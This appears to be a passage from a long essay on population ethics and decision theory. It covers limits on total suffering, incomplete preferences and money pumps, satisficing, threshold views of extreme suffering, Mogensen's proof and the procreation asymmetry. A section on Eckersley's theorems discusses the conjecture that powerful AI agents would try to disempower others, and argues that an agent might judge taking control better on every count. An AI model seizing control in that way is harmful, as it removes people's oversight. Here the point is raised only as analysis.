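A fixed limit on total suffering doesn't protect individuals, though someone might favour it because they think victims have a claim that gains to other people can't cancel. Ten people at −10 and one person at −100 both use up a limit of 100. The agent also ignores suffering until the total reaches the limit. With c at 100, it would choose Boost over an option with 1169 units of happiness and no suffering, accepting 100 units of suffering for one more unit of happiness. If every option exceeds the limit, the rule selects none of them, and the agent needs another principle, such as minimising N.

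### A limit in training a language model

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied a limit of this kind to a language model in *Safe RLHF*. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two answers they prefer, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Dai and colleagues asked people to judge helpfulness and harmfulness separately, and trained a separate model to predict each judgement. "Harmfulness" here covers 14 categories of risk in an answer, so it differs from both N and caused harm as defined above.

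Dai and colleagues then trained the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average harmfulness score below a limit. The multiplier on the harmfulness score rose when answers were too harmful and fell when they were safe enough. They compared this method with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights, 1 and 2, gave worse results than the adjustable multiplier.

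After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers to a set of test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the answers more helpful. Not all of this improvement can be attributed to the limit, because the later rounds also used new prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. The judges' rates of agreement are better evidence for keeping the aims separate. They agreed 69% of the time about helpfulness and 67% of the time about safety, but only 62% of the time when they had to give one overall preference.

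Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to be safe, but settled for a limit on the average because it was easier to train. As with the lottery between Growth and Relief, an acceptable average can include some very bad results. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) therefore distinguishes a safe answer from a safe average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and proposes a method that guarantees this with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and makes the trade-off as the model generates its answer.

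### Leaving options uncompared

An agent could set neither a weight nor a limit, and rank one option above another only if the first dominates the second. This produces a partial ranking, which covers only three of the ten pairs in the table of five options. The agent doesn't even rank Today against Empty, because Today has more happiness and Empty has less suffering.

Leaving two options uncompared is different from judging them equally good. The philosopher Seamus Bradley imagines someone who can't rank a scuba trip against a safari. If the two were equally good, adding $50 to the scuba trip would make it better than the safari, but the person may still be torn. Bradley advises never choosing an option when a better one is available, and otherwise ruling nothing out. The person may then choose either the safari or scuba with the $50 if those are the only options, but may not choose scuba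 without the money when scuba with it is available.

An agent can extend a partial ranking to more pairs of options by accepting a range of weights and ranking one option above another whenever it scores higher under every weight in the range. Nau, in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, gives this idea a formal basis by dropping the axiom that an agent can compare every pair of prospects and showing that a set of expected utilities can represent the resulting preferences.

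If the agent accepts every weight from 2 to 4, it can rank eight of the ten pairs, including Today above Empty and Growth above Boost. It can't rank Relief against Boost or Relief against Growth, because their order depends on the weight. Since Growth is better than Boost, the agent has to choose between Relief and Growth. Accepting this range of weights seems reasonable for someone who is sure that suffering matters more than happiness but unsure how much more.

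### Eckersley's uncertainty theorems

Eckersley (2019) argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that AI systems should leave some options unranked when they make high-stakes decisions about people's lives. His examples include systems that allocate doctors' time, assess the risk defendants pose, or control weapons. He relies on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which the section on creating happy people covers. Each theorem proves that no complete ranking of populations can meet all of a set of conditions that seem hard to deny.

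Eckersley considers several ways to avoid the problem. Designers could let a system learn its ranking from human judgements, but people who compare options in pairs will run into the same conflicts. A better formula for trading the aims against each other might work for today's population but give absurd results for a much larger one. Designers could also reject one of the conditions, but he thinks this is irresponsible while people disagree so much about which one.

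The usual way of collecting human judgements makes such conflicts harder to notice. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people comparing options for AI training generally have to state a preference and can't say the options are incomparable. Eckersley adds that when people can say they are unsure or indifferent, developers interpret this as missing information or a near tie, although the person may be torn between aims that can't be traded off against each other.

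His first theorem concerns impossibility results that work by producing a cycle. Suppose one condition requires outcome B to be better than outcome A, a second requires C to be better than B, and a third requires A to be better than C. The first two together imply that C is better than A, which contradicts the third.

An agent that keeps the first two conditions cannot leave A and C uncompared, because those conditions imply that C is better than A, which is the wrong ranking. The same problem arises whichever single condition the agent tries to leave uncertain. It also arises in longer cycles, where the remaining conditions form a chain that connects the two outcomes and so determines their ranking. The agent must therefore leave at least two conditions uncertain. Two are enough for one cycle, because the agent can hold that B is better than A and leave C uncompared with both.

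Eckersley proves a similar result for an agent that assigns probabilities to rankings. In a cycle of n conditions, every complete ranking violates at least one, so the probabilities of violating each condition must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/n or more. With three conditions, the agent must give at least one of them a one-in-three chance or more of being violated.

The first theorem also shows a drawback of partial rankings. If a condition requires B to be better than A, an agent that leaves them uncompared does not meet it. Eckersley's agent weakens two of the three conditions, whereas someone who rejects one can keep the other two in full. His approach makes more sense when all the conditions seem equally secure than when one is clearly the least secure.

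The agent also has to act. Eckersley's suggestions include doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random, treating the options it can't compare as equally good, searching for an option that is clearly better, and doing research that might settle the matter. He thinks none of them is ideal. Doing nothing is a particularly poor choice in the invented world, because it results in Today, which is worse than both Relief and Boost. Asking a person makes the decision more accountable, but that person may be just as undecided.

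Probabilities allow more flexible rules. The agent could take the option most likely to be best if its probability is far enough above the next option's, and otherwise ask for supervision. It could also choose at random among options that are likely enough to be best, a rule related to quantilisation, which a later section explains.

Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives will do so only if those others threaten a wide range of aims. The second claim is doubtful even for an agent with a partial ranking, because control over more resources could help it both to increase happiness and to reduce suffering. Taking control would then be better on both counts, so the agent would not be uncertain about whether to do it.

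### Losing out over a series of choices

An agent that can't rank some of its options may make a series of acceptable choices and end up with a worse result than it could have had. Suppose it is about to carry out Relief and someone offers it Boost instead. It can't rank the two, so it may accept. It may then swap Boost for Relief−, a version of Relief in which one of the ten people rises only to −1. It has never swapped an option for one that it ranks lower, but it will now bring about less relief than it first planned and no more happiness.

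In this example the agent might lose out, but it could also refuse the swaps. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a sequence in which certain principles of rational choice require the agent to take a loss. Applied to Relief and Boost, the agent faces up to four choices:

1. Take Relief−, or continue.
2. Take Relief−−, which is slightly worse than Relief−, or continue.
3. Take Boost, or continue.
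4. Choose between Relief and Boost−, a slightly worse version of Boost.

The agent reasons backwards from the end. At the fourth choice, it might take either option. So at the third, continuing might lead to Boost−, which is worse than Boost, and couldn't lead to anything the agent ranks above Boost. It would therefore take Boost. The second choice is then effectively between Relief−− and Boost, and the agent might take either. At the first choice, continuing might lead to Relief−− and couldn't lead to anything the agent ranks above Relief−. So it takes Relief−, although it could have had Relief by continuing three times.

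The agent could avoid the loss by planning from the start to continue until the last choice and then take Relief. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that what is rational at each point depends only on the choices still ahead, so an earlier plan makes no difference. Thornley replies in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* that conclusions like Gustafsson's are not theorems, because they need substantive assumptions, and he thinks a crucial one is probably false.

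In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Petersen proposes a rule for agents that are willing to plan. The agent compares whole plans, rules out any that lead to something worse than another plan would, and carries out one of the rest. It can plan for Relief or for Boost, but not for Relief−. Petersen proves that no sequence of choices can force an agent that follows this rule into such a loss. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) concludes that a rational agent need not act as if it were maximising expected utility.

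Some critics think the agent avoids losses only by acting as if its ranking were complete. *Why Not Subagents* claims that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete those preferences. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen answers that an agent that picks one of two options it doesn't rank against each other might pick the other if it faced the same choice again, so its behaviour doesn't reveal a fixed preference.

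But the agent can't vary its choices freely if they all affect the same totals. Suppose that on Monday it accepts 10 units of suffering for 20 units of happiness, and on Tuesday it refuses 10 units of suffering for 40 units of happiness. Each decision looks acceptable by itself, but refusing on Monday and accepting on Tuesday would have produced 20 more units of happiness with no more suffering. To avoid this, an agent that accepted Monday's trade must also accept Tuesday's. Its past choices gradually narrow the exchange rates it can use, even if it never chose a rate.

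That isn't a serious objection to beginning with a range of weights, since an agent can be unsure at first and still become consistent. It is a bigger problem for a charity or a government, where different people make the decisions and may not know what their colleagues have already accepted. They may need to agree on an exchange rate just to avoid waste.

### Good enough on both counts

An agent can also satisfice, which means settling for an option with enough happiness and little enough suffering. Chappell's *Willpower Satisficing* traces the idea to economists who saw it as a way to save the time and resources needed to search for the best option. In his Tanner Lectures, *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, the philosopher Michael Slote defends the bolder view that people can rationally turn down something better for themselves because what they have is good enough.

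Suppose an option is good enough if it has at least 800 units of happiness and at most 100 of suffering. The options Today, Relief and Boost all qualify, so the agent is allowed to keep Today and leave ten people in misery, even if it could relieve them without making anyone worse off. Slote's view is much less appealing here than in private life, because the agent is giving up other people's relief, whereas someone who turns down a second dessert gives up only their own pleasure.

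Ben Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, argues that, even worse, every version of the view he considers lets an agent bring about a worse outcome to prevent a better one. If Relief were going to happen anyway, an agent satisfied with Today would be allowed to stop it.

The agent can avoid this waste by choosing only among undominated options. Of the three that are good enough, this leaves Relief and Boost, and the agent may take either. That verdict is plausible if nobody can say which is better.

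Chappell revises satisficing differently. He thinks the best reason for it is that always doing the most good would ask too much of people, so the limit should apply to the burden on the agent. On his view, an act is wrong if the agent could have done more good with no greater burden, or with a burden within the limit of what morality can require. He measures burdens by willpower. Giving a large part of one's savings to charity takes great effort, but someone who set up the same transfer while sleepwalking would need less effort to leave it in place. He sets the limit at the effort one could expect from someone with just enough moral concern to avoid blame.

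This gives the limit a purpose, but Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, argues that no fixed limit on burdens can be right. He discusses Joe Slater's objection about acts that slightly exceed the limit but would do vastly more good than any act within it. Chappell's basic rule would let the agent decline such acts, although Chappell suggests raising the limit when much more is at stake. Weber instead proposes that an act is permissible when the ratio of good done to burden borne is high enough. This replaces the limit with another exchange rate, this time between the good of others and the agent's effort or welfare.

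The same complaint applies to limits on suffering. If c is 100, the agent must reject an option with 101 units of suffering even if it contains a million units of happiness. Weights are arbitrary too, since nobody has shown that w should be 3 rather than 4. But the agent can lose an enormous amount through a small error in a limit, and loses little through a small error in a weight, which matters only when two options are almost equally good.

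*Satisficing Utilitarianism as a Variation on Utilitarian Moral Theory* treats pain and pleasure symmetrically, so an agent may settle for good enough on either. Many people will find this harder to accept for pain, since those still suffering have an obvious complaint if more relief was available. Limits on harm are easier to defend as public rules than exchange rates between harm and good, because people who disagree about the rates may still agree on a maximum, and outsiders can check whether an agent has kept to it. These advantages depend on the agent keeping the limit even when breaking it would do a great deal of good, since an agent that raises the limit whenever doing so would produce enough happiness is using an exchange rate.

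## Whether happiness can outweigh extreme suffering

Someone may think that a happy year makes up for a pinprick but doubt that any number of happy years could make up for torture. According to the threshold view, happiness can outweigh milder suffering, but some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can outweigh it.

Suppose the threshold in the invented world of a hundred people is −50, and the agent gives happiness and suffering equal weight above it. Nobody falls below −50, so the agent ranks the five options as a classical utilitarian does, with Growth first at 1250. If one of the new people in Growth were at −60 instead of −10, the total would fall only to 1200, still the highest, but the agent would rank Growth last, even below Empty. A later section covers whether threshold views favour extinction in the real world.

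The threshold view is harder to dismiss than the absolute and lexical forms of negative utilitarianism because it avoids their worst results. An agent that held this view would not reduce a utopia to muzak and potatoes to prevent a pinprick. It would also choose Gustafsson's century of bliss followed by a pinprick over a world where someone is in agony for a century. Ord thinks the view has problems that are "not quite so bad" as those of the other two forms, and he can imagine someone accepting them.

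### The child in Omelas

Supporters of the view often begin with examples of the worst suffering. Ord quotes David Pearce, who writes that no amount of happiness can "notionally justify the indescribable horrors of Auschwitz". Ord shares the horror but points out that justifying an atrocity involves a close and deliberate connection between the atrocity and the happiness. People may object to that connection whether or not they think the happiness outweighs the suffering.

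Ursula K. Le Guin's short story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" raises the same question. The people of Omelas are very happy, but all their happiness depends on the misery of one starving child locked in a cellar, and it would end the day anyone rescued the child. Most citizens accept these terms once they learn of them, but a few leave the city and never return. Many readers sympathise with those who leave. Mayerfeld used William James's earlier version of the case to support the idea that no amount of bliss can make up for such suffering.

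Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, thinks that leaving the city in the story makes more sense as a refusal to be complicit in a wrong than as an attempt to make the world better, since the child still suffers. Readers may believe, as Nozick did, that there are limits on using one person for the benefit of others, and this belief implies nothing about whether happiness can outweigh suffering.

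To separate the two ideas, Mogensen imagines that the child is in a distant country. Nobody's happiness depends on her pain, but saving her would still destroy everything good about Omelas. Mayerfeld still has his intuition after this sort of change, but Mogensen no longer feels that the city's happiness is too little to justify letting her suffering continue. Ord suggests another test, in which a utopia built on the forced suffering of innocent people contains less suffering overall than the alternative society. Many people would still object to building it. Negative utilitarianism gives no reason to object, so these people's objection cannot come from giving suffering extra weight.

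Aaron Bergman, who defended the threshold view in 2025, imagined a perfectly rational and self-interested being who will live through every life in the world, one after another. Bergman thinks this being would refuse seventy years of the worst possible torture, no matter how much bliss it was offered afterwards. Nobody in the example exploits anyone, which removes the worry about complicity, but the example relies on Bergman's guess about how such a being would choose.

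Ord distrusts guesses of this kind because people feel much the same about a million as about a billion. Someone who refuses the torture for a thousand years of bliss, and just as firmly for a trillion, may not be responding to the difference. Vinding (2022), in *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality*, points to an opposing bias, "intensity neglect", which may keep comfortable people from grasping how bad the worst pain is. Both biases are probably real. Testimony from people who have been in agony helps to correct the second, but a patient in severe pain is badly placed to judge the value of a trillion good years.

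### Mogensen's proof

Mogensen gives an argument for the threshold view that relies much less on imagining extremes. Write X ≽ Y if population X is at least as good as population Y, and X ≻ Y if X is better. X + Y is the two populations combined. Let t be one tortured life and b one life that is only just not worth living, so that 5b means five such lives. The argument has five premises:

- **Completeness.** For any two populations, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
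- **Transitivity.** If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- **Separability.** X ≽ Y exactly when X + Z ≽ Y + Z, so people whom a choice leaves unaffected make no difference to it.
- **No Reverse Repugnant Conclusion.** For some number m, m tortured lives are worse than any number of barely bad lives. In symbols, nb ≻ mt for every n.
- **Bad lives can always outweigh good ones.** For any population X and any group Y of good lives, there is some n for which X ≻ X + Y + nb.

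As Tim Mulgan states it, the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion says that ten billion people living long lives in excruciating agony would be less bad than some vast population whose lives are almost worth living. Classical utilitarians have to accept this. If each life in agony has a value of −1000 and each life almost worth living has a value of −1, the ten billion lives in agony total −10 trillion, so a little over ten trillion of the other lives would be worse. Mulgan finds this at least as hard to believe as the original Repugnant Conclusion.

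The first half of the proof shows that even one tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad lives. Suppose it is not. By completeness, there is then some number k for which

t ≽ kb.

Separability allows us to add the same lives to both sides. Adding t gives 2t ≽ kb + t, and adding kb instead gives kb + t ≽ 2kb. By transitivity,

2t ≽ 2kb.

Repeating these steps eventually gives mt ≽ mkb, which contradicts the fourth premise, that m tortured lives are worse than any number of barely bad ones. For example, if one tortured life were no worse than a thousand barely bad lives, ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten trillion barely bad ones. Anyone who rejects the claim about ten billion tortured lives must also reject the claim about one.

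The second half brings in happiness. Take any population X and any group Y of good lives, however many and however good. By the fifth premise, there is some n for which

X ≻ X + Y + nb.

The first half showed that nb ≻ t, so by separability

X + Y + nb ≻ X + Y + t.

By transitivity, X ≻ X + Y + t. Adding nobody is therefore better than adding all the good lives and one tortured life. This conclusion is the threshold view applied to whole lives.

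Since the result is about whole lives, it does not imply that happiness can never make up for agony within one person's life. A woman who has an hour of agony followed by forty very happy years does not have a tortured life in Mogensen's sense. This matters for Ord's complaint that negative utilitarians reject trades that benefit everyone. A threshold for single experiences would rule out accepting the hour of agony for the sake of the happy years, even if that were clearly good for her, while a threshold for whole lives would not.

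### What it costs to resist

Mogensen wants to find out what we would have to believe to reject the conclusion, but he does not claim that we should accept it.

He cannot take seriously the idea of rejecting transitivity, although Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have argued against it. Some theories reject separability. For example, if average welfare is what matters, adding a person at +5 makes a world worse when its average is 10 and better when its average is 2. The average includes the dead, so whether to have a child might depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Parfit objected that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children".

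Giving up completeness is more plausible, since some populations may be too different to rank. But the proof uses completeness only in its first half, so the second half still shows that adding m tortured lives makes things worse, however many good lives are added with them. Even if m is ten billion, as in Mulgan's example, the future could contain that many tortured lives. Mogensen cites an estimate that the expected number of future people is 10²⁸, in which case one tortured life in every 10¹⁸ would be enough. He also shows that, without completeness, adding good lives along with a single tortured life can never count as an improvement, though the two outcomes may be impossible to rank.

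Many philosophers will respond by accepting the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. Mogensen notes that Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson see nothing repugnant in it, and he allows that his argument may be a reason to believe it. A person could also try to stay neutral, denying both that enough barely bad lives would be worse than the m tortured ones and that the tortured ones are worse than any number of barely bad lives. This requires leaving some populations unranked. If every pair could be ranked, some number of barely bad lives would be at least as bad as the tortured ones, and adding one more would make them worse than the tortured ones. Staying neutral also doesn't restore the value of a happy future, because an outcome with enough tortured lives still cannot be better than one without the new people, however happy the rest of them are.

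The remaining option is to deny the fifth premise and hold that some lives are so good that no number of barely bad lives can outweigh them. Mogensen describes a theory with this result, lexical total utilitarianism, which gives each life two numbers. The first measures how well the life goes in deep matters, such as autonomy and meaning, and the second measures more trivial goods and bads. The population with the higher total of first numbers is better, and the total of second numbers only breaks ties.

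Suppose an excellent life is (1, 0), a tortured life is (−1, 0) and a barely bad life is (0, −1). One excellent life and a trillion barely bad ones add up to (1, −1,000,000,000,000), which is better than nothing because the first number is positive. One tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad ones, so the theory avoids the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. But two excellent lives outweigh one tortured life, so the theory also avoids the threshold view.

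Mogensen thinks this choice could determine whether the world is good on balance. A cod may produce a million young, almost all of which die very early. About 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, and in one study of chickens raised for meat, about 28% were in some pain from leg problems just before slaughter. If such lives are slightly worse than no life at all, and enough bad lives can always outweigh good ones, the number of animals could easily make the world bad on balance. If good lives can't always be outweighed in this way, an optimist can say that the best human lives are worth more than any number of slightly bad animal lives.

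The proof should trouble someone who thinks that no number of mild misfortunes could be worse than mass torture, but that enough of them could outweigh any amount of flourishing. It is much less of a problem for a classical utilitarian, who already thinks that enough mild misfortunes could be worse than mass torture and could outweigh any amount of flourishing. Baker notes that theories that give priority to the best or the worst lives are popular because they avoid repugnant conclusions. He argues against them by appealing to how good and bad lives seem to outweigh each other.

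### A chain from agony to a pinprick

Ord argues against the threshold view by imagining a million people in extreme agony whose pain is reduced one barely detectable step at a time until each has only a pinprick. If no step makes an infinite difference, the suffering at each level is only finitely many times as bad as at the next. With a thousand steps, each halving the badness, the agony would be about 10³⁰¹ times as bad as the pinpricks, which is still a finite ratio.

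Ord then reduces the number of people from a million to one, again without any infinite jump. A happy year can outweigh one pinprick. Finally, he adds happiness in small steps until there is enough to outweigh the agony of a million people. To stop the argument, a supporter of the threshold view has to accept one of three breaks:

- Two almost identical intensities of pain differ infinitely in badness.
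- At some point, one more pinprick makes the total infinitely worse.
- There is some small increase in value that no further happiness could produce.

Some suffering could be impossible to outweigh even if nothing is infinitely bad. Suppose that happiness can never add more than 1000 units of value to the world, however much of it there is. Then no amount of happiness could outweigh suffering worse than −1000. But the value of a new happy life would shrink as the world filled with happy people, including people in distant places and times. Parfit's remark that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether we should have children applies here too.

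A break between neighbouring intensities is the more common choice. Vinding (2020), in *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, objects to critics who picture the threshold as an exact temperature at which a hot object suddenly becomes infinitely worse to touch. He thinks the threshold should depend on how bad an experience feels, which a small change in temperature could greatly affect. This is a fair correction, but Ord's steps already measure the intensity of suffering, and each is barely detectable.

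### Gradual priority

Vinding (2020), in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, gives examples in which extreme suffering has priority over mild suffering without any abrupt break between neighbouring levels. A small invented case shows how this is possible. Suppose that each additional person with the same pain adds half as much badness as the one before:

| People in pain | Mild | Medium | Severe |
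|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 10.5 | 15.75 |
| Any number | below 8 | below 12 | below 18 |

One severe pain has a badness of 9, while the total badness of mild pains never reaches 8, however many there are. One severe pain is therefore worse than any number of mild pains. Yet three medium pains are worse than one severe pain, and three mild pains are worse than one medium pain. So at each step on the scale, enough of the milder pains are worse than one of the more severe pains.

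This example works only because it breaks separability. The second person in severe pain adds 4.5 rather than 9, so their suffering counts half as much merely because someone else is suffering too. Few people who care about extreme suffering will want to accept that. If we restore separability and keep the ranking complete and transitive, the reasoning in the first half of Mogensen's proof applies. If a few medium pains are at least as bad as one severe pain, and a few mild pains are at least as bad as one medium pain, then enough mild pains must be at least as bad as a severe one.

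An agent could instead leave some neighbouring pains unranked. Thornley's *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology* shows that theories that give priority to the best lives face a similar choice. Either some good life is better than any number of slightly worse ones, or the ranking of populations is radically incomplete. In the published version (2021), he argues that theories without such priorities face an analogous dilemma, so the problem gives us little reason to prefer them. If he is right, Ord's chain reveals an awkward feature of threshold views, but their rivals have a similar one.

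Bergman makes the change gradual in another way. On his view, the happiness needed to make up for suffering rises without limit as the suffering approaches the threshold. For example, if s is the intensity of the suffering and the threshold is 100, the happiness required might be

100s / (100 − s).

The amount of happiness needed to outweigh the suffering is 100 units at an intensity of 50, 900 at 90, 9,900 at 99 and 99,900 at 99.9. At 100, no amount is enough. Because the agent already requires an enormous amount of happiness just below this threshold, the step to an infinite amount may seem less arbitrary.

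The curve helps with trades between happiness and suffering but not with trades between different kinds of suffering. *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, a blog post replying to Bergman, compares one person in extreme suffering with a billion people whose suffering is just short of extreme. An agent with Bergman's threshold must prefer that the billion suffer, and the same would be true of a trillion. A mugger who threatened to torture one person could make the agent inflict almost equally bad suffering on any number of others, without making anyone happier.

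Bergman answers in the comments that "barely" is misleading, because suffering just below the threshold would feel extremely different. He compares extreme suffering to the number 1. Someone who subtracts a third, then a ninth, then a twenty-seventh, and so on, will never get down to 0.2. Extreme suffering might likewise become less bad at every step without ceasing to be extreme. But Bergman's steps keep shrinking, while Ord's are all just large enough to notice. Bergman's answer works only if no finite series of barely noticeable steps connects agony to ordinary pain, which is hard to believe given how real pain fades. He later wrote that such objections had made him less confident that some suffering can never be outweighed.

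The threshold could instead apply to the total amount of suffering, so that the combined suffering of a billion people just short of agony would also cross it. *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* objects that a tiny addition of suffering could then outweigh any amount of happiness. If the total were just below the threshold, the agent would have to prevent someone from stepping on a piece of Lego rather than bring great joy to millions. Whether ice cream could make up for being poked with a paperclip might also depend on whether someone broke a leg ten thousand years ago, since that suffering would count towards the total.

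### Adding without real numbers

Bergman argued that adding up welfare doesn't commit anyone to accepting that enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, though some utilitarians think it does. Utilitarians hold that only consequences matter, that welfare is the only thing that makes them good or bad, that everyone's welfare counts equally, and that we should add it up and maximise the total. None of these claims requires welfare to be an ordinary real number.

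An agent could describe each outcome with a pair of numbers (−E, W), where E is the number of cases of extreme suffering and W is the balance of all other happiness and suffering. It adds pairs part by part, so (−1, 30) plus (0, 20) is (−1, 50). It compares pairs by the first number and uses the second only to break ties, so (0, 1) is better than (−1, 1,000,000), and no increase in W can change this. The agent treats everyone alike, adds up their welfare and chooses the highest total. Its ranking is also complete, transitive and separable.

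Real numbers, unlike these pairs, have the Archimedean property, which means that enough copies of any positive gain will exceed any given loss. This property allows enough happiness to outweigh torture, so anyone who argues that happiness can always outweigh suffering has to defend the property rather than assume it.

One might try to defend it with expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived from a set of axioms about preferences. But one of these axioms, continuity, already excludes the threshold view. According to continuity, if A is better than B and B is better than C, there is some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, for which

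a chance p of A and a chance 1 − p of C is exactly as good as B.

Continuity requires that a gamble between a wonderful life and a life of torture be better than a mediocre life for sure, if the risk of torture is small enough. A strict threshold agent refuses the gamble however small the risk. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that if one weakens continuity, each utility can be a list of numbers ranked by priority, much like Bergman's pairs.

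Bergman is right about the mathematics, so just pointing out that utilitarians add doesn't refute the threshold view. But the same mathematics would allow an agent to put toothache, or happiness, in the first place of the pair, so it gives no reason to put extreme suffering there. Continuity also looks more attractive in ordinary choices than Bergman's examples suggest. A driver who takes a longer, prettier road slightly increases the risk of a crash that would leave someone in agony, and few people think this is always a mistake.

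### A small chance of torture

When outcomes are uncertain, a threshold agent would naturally compare options by the expected number of cases of extreme suffering, and consider anything else only if these numbers are equal, which they almost never are. Even choosing one flavour of ice cream over another must change the probability of someone's agony by a minute amount, so the agent would have to work out which flavour was safer before considering which tasted better. Similarly, if Boost reduced the chance of one case of torture by one in a trillion, the agent would choose it over Relief, giving no weight to the relief of ten people in misery.

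Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that theories with absolute priorities risk becoming irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical. If the priority applies only when an act is certain to cause extreme suffering, it hardly ever applies. If it applies at any probability, it determines every decision. If it applies only above some cut-off, two acts can each be permissible although doing both is not. For example, if the cut-off is one in a million and each of two acts has a 0.6 in a million chance of causing torture, the agent may do either act but not both, because together they carry a risk of about 1.2 in a million.

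The agent could apply the cut-off to its whole plan, which would deal with the pair of acts. But many agents could each follow an acceptable plan and together cause a great deal of torture. If each of eight billion people took a one-in-a-million risk of causing someone to be tortured, there would be 8,000 victims on average. An agent with a cut-off would not object to any one of these choices, though it would condemn a single decision with the same result.

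Bergman accepts that even the smallest reduction in the risk of extreme suffering should come first. He reasons that anyone who would not accept one actual case of torture in return for ten billion blissful lives should also refuse a one-in-ten-billion risk of torture for the sake of one blissful life. This position is consistent, and it is a useful warning against rounding risks down to zero when many people will take them. But it also means that an agent could never enjoy anything, or help anyone in ordinary pain, if doing so raised the risk of extreme suffering at all.

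Mogensen describes a more flexible rule from Nebel's version of lexical total utilitarianism. The more important number takes complete priority only when the options differ in it by more than some minimum. A smaller difference can still decide between two options if the loss in the less important number is small enough; otherwise the options are unranked. If this rule were applied to risk, the driver could take the prettier road. But a thousand small risks, each of which the agent was free to take, could add up to a difference above the minimum, and Huemer's paradox would return. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that theories with absolute priorities can still give satisfactory guidance under risk.

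Risk also makes Ord's chain harder to escape. Even if Bergman is right that there is a gap between extreme suffering and everything milder, an agent can cross it in small steps of probability. At first, one person is certain to suffer just below the threshold, and there is enough happiness to outweigh this. Each step adds one in a trillion to the chance that the person will suffer extremely instead, and enormously improves everyone else's lives. If every step is an improvement, then after a trillion steps the extreme suffering is certain and the happiness outweighs it. The threshold agent must say that at some step no benefit could justify adding one in a trillion to the risk. This is harder to defend than a gap between two kinds of experience, because probability has no such gap, however pain works.

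The agent could keep most of what attracts people to the threshold view by giving extreme suffering an enormous but finite weight. As the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical priority in practice* points out, someone can give extreme suffering priority in practice without believing that it has priority in theory. Suppose that it takes a trillion happy years to outweigh an hour of the worst agony. An agent that used this weighting would refuse to cause such an hour for any benefit it could realistically bring about. But it would treat a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of the same agony as a loss of about a third of a second of happy life, so a risk that small would rarely affect everyday choices, such as which ice cream to buy.

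## Whether creating happy people counts as doing good

In the invented world of a hundred people, Growth adds 500 units of happiness, all experienced by fifty people who would otherwise never have lived, and 50 units of suffering, all experienced by five others. A classical utilitarian counts this as a net gain of 450 units. Many people think instead that the fifty happy lives give an agent no reason to choose Growth, while the five miserable ones give it a reason not to.

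### The procreation asymmetry

The philosopher Jan Narveson first discussed this pair of beliefs in 1967. His slogan was "we are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Jeff McMahan later named the pair the Asymmetry, and most philosophers now call it the procreation asymmetry.

In *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, Frick (2014) distinguishes a claim about reasons from a claim about value. The first is that we have a strong moral reason not to create someone who would foreseeably be miserable, but no moral reason to create someone just because they would be happy. The second is that a new miserable life makes the world worse, while a new happy life doesn't make it better. An agent that ranks outcomes needs the claim about value, which Frick tries to derive from the claim about reasons.

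Ordinary decisions seem to fit the asymmetry. Frick quotes John Broome's observation that people saved by safer roads go on to have descendants, whose combined welfare is usually far greater than their own. Yet nobody includes the descendants when working out how much a safer road is worth. Broome argued against the asymmetry for almost fifteen years but admits that he still finds it intuitive.

The harm-benefit asymmetry doesn't explain these judgements. As Frick points out, our reasons not to create a miserable person seem just as strong as our reasons not to make an existing person miserable. Only our reasons to provide happiness seem to weaken or disappear when the person doesn't exist yet.

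In *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, Chappell suggests that the difference comes from what morality can demand. Raising a child takes years of effort, while avoiding having one usually takes much less. Prospective parents may therefore be free to decline, just as people are free to decline other good deeds that would require a great sacrifice. This explains well why nobody has a duty to have children. But choosing Growth requires no sacrifice from the agent in the example, so anyone who still sees no reason to choose it needs a different explanation.

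### Whose welfare counts

One natural defence is that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. Growth is no better for the original hundred, and it isn't better for the fifty happy newcomers if existing can't be better for a person than never existing. But by the same reasoning, Today isn't better than Growth for the five miserable newcomers, so this principle gives the agent no reason to avoid creating them.

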